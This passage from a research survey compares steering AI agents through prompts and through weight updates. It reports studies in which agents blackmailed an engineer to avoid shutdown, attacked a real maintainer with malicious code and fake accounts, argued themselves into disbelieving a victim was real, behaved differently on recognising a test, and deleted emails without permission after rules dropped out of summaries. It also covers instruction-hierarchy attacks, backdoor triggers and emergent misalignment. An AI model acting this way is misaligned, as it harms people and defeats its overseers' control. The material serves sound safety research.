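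TV measures the distance between two distributions, r_max is the largest possible reward, and x′ in the second term comes from the untrained prompter. The first term depends on how far the frozen model is from the ideally trained one, and no rewriting can reduce it. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't establish the size of the actual loss.

GPT-4 compared responses with and without the prompter in 12 comparisons of 100 requests each. The prompter won more often in 11 and tied in the other, with a largest lead of 67 wins to 23. However, the frozen models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments show that rewriting can add to such training, but not that it can replace it. The requests were also ordinary questions, so the experiments did not test agents with an incentive to break a rule.

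### Facts and prohibitions in an agent's context

Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested agents in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue their goals through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Explicit prohibitions in the prompt made misconduct less frequent but did not prevent it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario in which the agent could sabotage cancer research. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the new name did not permit misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model became detached from the character it had learned in safety training and reverted to behaving like the AIs in stories in its pretraining data.

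A more serious case arose outside fiction in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual safeguards against hacking were off, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

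In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run to find out which information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, a program periodically replaces the agent's full record with a written summary so that the context does not overflow. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

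Researchers made as many as 16 edits, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 edits, the model continued the attack in every observed run.

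They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. With this section and all 16 edits, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition had a large effect, although the facts alone had none. With so few runs, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Nobody tested the prohibition without the facts, so its effect may have depended on them. A developer would also normally put such a rule in the system prompt, where it might influence the model more than it would in a summary.

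Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The wording of the question made a difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in the Anthropic models Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, possibly in part because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that the exercise might be an alignment test.

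### Not understood, outweighed or not believed

A prompt can fail to change an agent's conduct for at least three reasons: the model did not understand the text, other aims outweighed it, or the model did not believe it. "Believe" here means only that the model's later reasoning relies on the text.

Asking the model directly tests its understanding. Mythos 5's answers improved as the summary included more facts, so unclear wording can't explain why the attacks continued. But a model that can answer a question does not necessarily consider the answer while it works. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The lack of such reasoning in the other runs has more than one possible explanation.

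There is good evidence of disbelief. Mythos 5's reasoning often included the claim that the maintainer was simulated. One argument for this was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged:

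odds after = odds before × P(file | simulated) / P(file | real) = odds before × 1.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often they appeared when models had to say whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested. All the arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often the further it got in the task, though the evidence did not support it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the errors, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them.

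Disbelief does not cover the cases in which the model's answers acknowledged a real victim. A simple model of a decision illustrates how an aim can outweigh a fact. Suppose the agent attacks whenever

B > p · H + F,

where B is the value it places on completing the task, p the probability that the victim is real, H the weight it gives to harming a real person and F the weight of breaking an explicit rule. Let B = 3, H = 2 and F = 0. Raising p from 0.2 to 1 raises the right-hand side from 0.4 to 2, and the agent still attacks. No fact about the victim can stop it, because p can't exceed 1. A prohibition with F = 2 raises the total to 4, and the agent stops.

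This would explain why a prohibition worked better than facts, but the experiment does not prove it. The prohibition may instead have settled a doubt about which targets the exercise allowed. The model also still showed disbelief in at least one of the three remaining attacks, where it weighed the contradictory statements in the summary before attacking. All of this evidence depends on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what determined its actions.

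The best way to correct an agent's conduct depends on what caused it. Clearer wording helps only if the model misunderstood the prompt, and a firmer rule helps if other aims outweighed the instruction. If the model doesn't believe its prompt, the developer can add evidence the model can check, or remove its access to anything it could damage.

An agent that always believed its prompt would also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other security exercises in which the prompts wrongly stated that Claude models were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

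Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a target described as within the exercise's limits, and recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the exercise, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. A model that stops for practical reasons may attack more often when attacking is easier.

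These rates are an imperfect measure of alignment. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models recognised the exercise as a test of alignment more often than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better values and how much from recognising the test.

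### Training on good conduct and on reasons for it

Alignment training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues studied this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The tests became public after the model's pretraining had ended, so they could not have appeared in its pretraining data.

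The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often. The researchers removed the extra instructions before training, so the model learned from the responses alone.

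A third dataset changed the situation as well. In it, a person asks for advice about a dilemma of their own, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant explains what it recommends. The assistant itself has no temptation to resist and no tools to use. These were the results:

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
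| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data produced the same result as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, using about 1/28 as many tokens. The more important difference, which this first test did not show, appeared in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

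The two datasets differ in more than whether they give reasons, so comparing them does not show that reasons generalise and examples do not. The larger sets of similar dilemmas also contained ethical reasoning, and they still failed to improve the audit results. The training data's distance from the test may therefore matter as much as the presence of reasons, since a model can't do well by learning to recognise blackmail scenarios if its training contains none. The quality of the explanations clearly mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model revised the advice, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

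They trace the original problem to the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, in which nearly all the data meant to make the models harmless consisted of conversations without tools. Such data had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents. In one experiment, adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to such conversations made training reduce misconduct in the dilemmas faster, even though the tools were never needed.

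A similar gap might explain why Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack and then carried it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the details of that training and could not test this. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out after that, so good results on fictional dilemmas evidently do not guarantee good conduct in a long security exercise. Lindsey writes more generally, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

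### From a published constitution to trained conduct

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic's document is called Claude's constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues used it in prompts as well as in training. They produced the advice dataset as follows:

1. They divided the constitution into short sections.
2. A model invented situations in which a person needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
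3. Claude wrote the person's request and then improved it.
4. Claude answered, with a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
5. Claude reread the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in its context, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.
6. Training on the finished conversations changed the weights of the model.

The model that writes the data has the constitution in its context, and training then transfers the constitution's effect into weights. This resembles the context distillation described in the previous section, except that the student learns from finished texts instead of the teacher's token probabilities. Step 5 is the revision that greatly affected the results.

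A prompt can also stay in place during training to make good conduct harder to learn. Kutasov and colleagues used training examples in which the system prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but the responses showed good conduct anyway. This reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite its instructions.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs act admirably, all written by language models. This training worked like additional pretraining. Training on a large, well-made collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations with the same information did. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less,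 so they had not merely learned to recite it.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and that it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

Training of this kind can't replace the prompt entirely. No constitution can list the computers that a particular security exercise allows an agent to attack, so the agent has to get such facts from its context, and training can only influence how it uses them. Training also seems to leave a gap between the model and the character the constitution describes. After learning the constitution, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude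 Opus 4.5.

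## How long each kind of change lasts and what else it alters

A change made through the context lasts only while its text, or something that follows from it, is in the input. It ends when the user starts a new session, when old text drops out of a full context window, or when a summary replaces the agent's full record and omits the text. Such a replacement also let Järviniemi and colleagues add a prohibition to Mythos 5's context. To carry a change into later sessions, a program has to save the text, for example as a memory file or playbook, and load it again. A weight update affects every later use of the model without any added text in the input, until someone changes the weights again.

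### Rules that disappear from summaries

Context compaction replaces a long record with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user gave permission. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, a program compacted it and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing.

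Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so it only partly restored the rule's effect, possibly because the summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary had turned the request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

Wang and colleagues then inserted rules into other conversations and agent records of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the rules. Summaries of shorter records kept many more, up to about 90% when the record had 10,000 tokens.

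*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses with stronger models. The agents had to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. This happened even though the prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The losses can't explain why some agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

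In 44 recorded sessions with real users, summaries preserved 81% of the users' 269 constraints. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the context. This also helps explain why the 81% is so much higher than the 17% above. Many of the users' constraints described the product, while Wang and colleagues inserted rules into material produced without those rules.

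Rules that training has already put into the weights are much less vulnerable to compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Five tasks involved company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and four involved prohibitions that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. No model broke a rule that was in its context. After compaction, the violation rate was 50% for the company rules and 6% for the prohibitions.

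These summaries were deliberately short, which makes the rates higher than they would be with longer summaries. When Chen raised the limit from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Violations also depended on which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

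The position of a rule also affects how long it lasts. Many programs exempt the system prompt from compaction, and rules placed there stayed fully effective. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in a stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. Copying the rule back into the context after each compaction kept violations at zero and took only about 47 tokens.

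### Rules that lose force while still in the context

An agent may also stop obeying a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents read a file of eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session and were later asked for a detailed report. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule.

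One possible explanation is that a required item appears in the agent's earlier answers, which then serve as examples, while obeying a ban leaves less visible evidence in them. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for deployed agents, because the rules came from a file instead of the system prompt, and writing a detailed report encourages the use of bullet points. It also doesn't show how quickly bans on harmful actions weaken.

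An agent's overall goal seems to last better. Arike and colleagues introduced a test of this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) and found that all the agents drifted from their goals to some extent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with newer models, which managed a simulated fund for profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted, they continued its drift. The record of past actions worked like a set of unintended demonstrations.

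### One channel for instructions and everything else

A language model reads its instructions, the user's messages and the web pages it opens as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each message begins and what kind of source it came from, but nothing in self-attention makes the model obey one source over another, so it has to learn to do that in training.

Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), system messages come first, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages and tool outputs. For example, if the application developer tells the model to tutor students without giving away answers, and a student asks for the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0, the model should help the student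 factor the equation instead.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets of responses. If B_{i−1} contains the responses that all higher-ranked messages allow, and C_i those that the next message allows, then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if this set is not empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

No response can both give and withhold the answer, so the model ignores the student's request. If the student instead asked for an explanation in French, the model should choose a response that satisfies both messages.

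Researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked messages. Another model wrote the lower-ranked message, and a short program checked whether the response obeyed the higher-ranked one. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people adapted their attempts to make the model disobey, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

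The update also slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older model on a set of ordinary requests, from 71% to 66%, even though Guo and colleagues had mixed other tasks into the training to prevent such losses. Its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed.

Steering by prompt therefore depends on earlier weight updates. A company's system prompt can restrain a user only to the extent that training makes the model rank it above the user's messages. Models still differ greatly in how reliably they follow this ranking. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for a security company, tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark* and found overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models followed system instructions over conflicting user messages in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's instructions over conflicting text in tool outputs in only 69.6%.

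Scores are lower still when an agent must rank many sources. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 ranks in one prompt. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of ten models passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5% despite scoring over 99% on tests with two ranks. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring, because a model passes a task only if it obeys every instruction that should prevail. The coding tasks have six such instructions on average. A model that obeyed each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all six about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40).

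### Unlikely behaviour that a context can bring back

Alignment training usually makes bad behaviour rare without removing it altogether. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some context can then bring it back. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

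P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Training gives the ill-behaved part a small initial weight, α. A context then shifts the weights of the two parts by Bayes' rule, just as evidence shifts the probabilities b(ξ) of possible tasks.

The theorem's three main assumptions are that α is greater than zero, that the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ, and that the two parts remain distinguishable. They are distinguishable if, however many sentences P₋ has already produced, the logarithm of the ratio of the next sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ exceeds a constant β on average. If the assumptions hold, then for every ε > 0 there is a context after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

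Making the behaviour rarer increases the necessary length only slowly. For the simpler case in which each response is either good or bad, slides on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* give the bound

share of good responses < 1 / (1 + e^(β|x| − log(1/α))),

where |x| is the number of sentences in the context. With α = 1/1,000 and β = 0.5, the bound reaches 50% at about 14 sentences and 4% at 20. If training makes α a thousand times smaller, the bound reaches 50% at about 28 sentences, only twice as many.

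The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the framework also makes other assumptions. If each sentence a model writes has a 0.1% chance of being rude, whatever came before, then no context can make the model reliably rude, so it violates at least one of these assumptions. The theorem applies to models in which earlier text can change how likely the behaviour is, and language models learn such dependencies from their pretraining data.

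Wolf and colleagues proved that a protective prompt offers only finite protection, under further assumptions that include a limit on how much the ratio of probabilities varies. In the version published in 2024, they note that the third assumption can be weakened so that the difference between the two parts may shrink as the context grows, if it shrinks slowly enough.

Later work has reduced the practical risk without refuting the theorem. After the hierarchy training described above, GPT-5-Mini still failed 11.8% of the tests in which people adapted to it. Because the theorem concerns a frozen model, the slides list changes to the weights or to the network's internal activations as possible remedies. The theorem also doesn't cover restrictions outside the model, such as withholding access to a payment system, which prevents an agent from making a payment whatever its context contains.

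### Skills that a weight update can erase

A weight update can't drop out of a summary, but it may change behaviour that its developer wanted to keep. Researchers call the loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures it by backward transfer,

BWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1,

where K is the number of training stages and R_{i,k} the accuracy on task k after stage i. If a model scores 80% on its first task after learning it and 65% after learning a second, its backward transfer is −15 points.

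The measure also applies to prompts, because an agent can lose skills when a program rewrites its prompt, as happened with GEPA's prompts on financial questions. Saving a separate prompt for each task takes very little space. Full fine-tuning requires the developer to store a complete set of weights for each task, although low-rank adapters are much smaller.

Methods that change less tend to forget less, but they may learn less. Harrington and colleagues tested Cartridges, which freezes the main network and trains a small added component for each stage, and In-place TTT, which temporarily updates weights for each input. Both were less sensitive to a change of subject than the prompt methods, but neither improved steadily across subjects.

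A developer who tests only the new skill can easily miss what the model has forgotten. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that a new model release may behave differently on tasks a company has already checked, even if its average ability has improved. They recommend repeating the old tests after each update in deployments that change often.

### Misconduct that spreads beyond its examples

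In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some that argued AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

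In a control experiment, the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. A careless or malicious programmer might write code with hidden flaws, so training on it may make the model more likely to respond like such a person in other conversations, unless the request gives an innocent reason for the flaws.

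Examples in the context can have a similar effect. Afonin and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), gave three leading models bad answers from one narrow field, followed by unrelated questions. With 64 examples, between 2% and 17% of the new answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the examples. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 58%. Betley and colleagues used different models and questions, so we can't tell from these rates whether fine-tuning or examples in the context are more dangerous.

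The effect in context also depends on how the examples are presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same harmful answers presented as demonstrations, evidence, the assistant's earlier replies or tool output. Presenting them as demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 30 to 32 percentage points on a susceptible Gemini model, though the size of the effect varied between models. As in the experiment with the security class, the same harmful material caused less misalignment when the context made it less of an example for the model to follow.

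Removing the examples from a frozen model's prompt ends their direct effect, while misalignment from fine-tuning remains in every conversation, including those with people who know nothing about the training. Broad generalisation can also be useful. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give good advice, its behaviour as an agent also improved.

### Reading and undoing a change

A person can read a prompt and delete a sentence from it, but can't reliably predict its effect by reading it. When Zhang, Li and colleagues changed how the ranks were written but kept their order, so that the meaning stayed the same to a person, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by more than 8%.

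Weights are harder still to inspect, because they are millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. A developer can read the training data instead, but someone reading those 6,000 coding examples would probably not have predicted that the model would talk about enslaving humans. Tests can also miss a change. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and its broader misalignment also appeared only with that phrase.

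A person's access to the model determines which changes they can make or undo. In the table below, the developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product with it, and the user uses that product. In its hierarchy, OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer".

| Change | Who can usually make it | What it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message or example | User | The current session | Start a new session |
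| Stored memory or playbook | User, deployer or the agent itself | Sessions that load it | Delete the entry |
| System prompt | Deployer | Every session in the product | Restore the old text |
| Low-rank adapter | Developer, or a deployer with access to fine-tuning | Every use with the adapter | Remove the adapter |
| Update to all weights | Developer, or anyone who has the weights | Every use of that version | Load an earlier version |

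A developer can delete one bad entry from a playbook and leave the others in place. Training stores many lessons in the same weights, so going back to an earlier version to remove a bad lesson also removes every useful one learned since. If the developer has distilled a prompt into the weights, deleting the prompt no longer removes its effect.

Even without distillation, deleting an instruction may not end its effect. Menon and colleagues had agents manage the simulated fund for profit for 15 steps, then replaced the goal in the system prompt with reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Their context still included their earlier profit-seeking actions, along with messages from the simulation opposing the new goal. Such messages alone had hardly affected either model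 in the 30-step test, so the record of earlier actions probably contributed. To undo an instruction reliably, a deployer may therefore have to clear the agent's history too, and lose any useful information it contains.

Whether a developer can fully undo a weight update depends on who holds copies of the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace a faulty version for everyone at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
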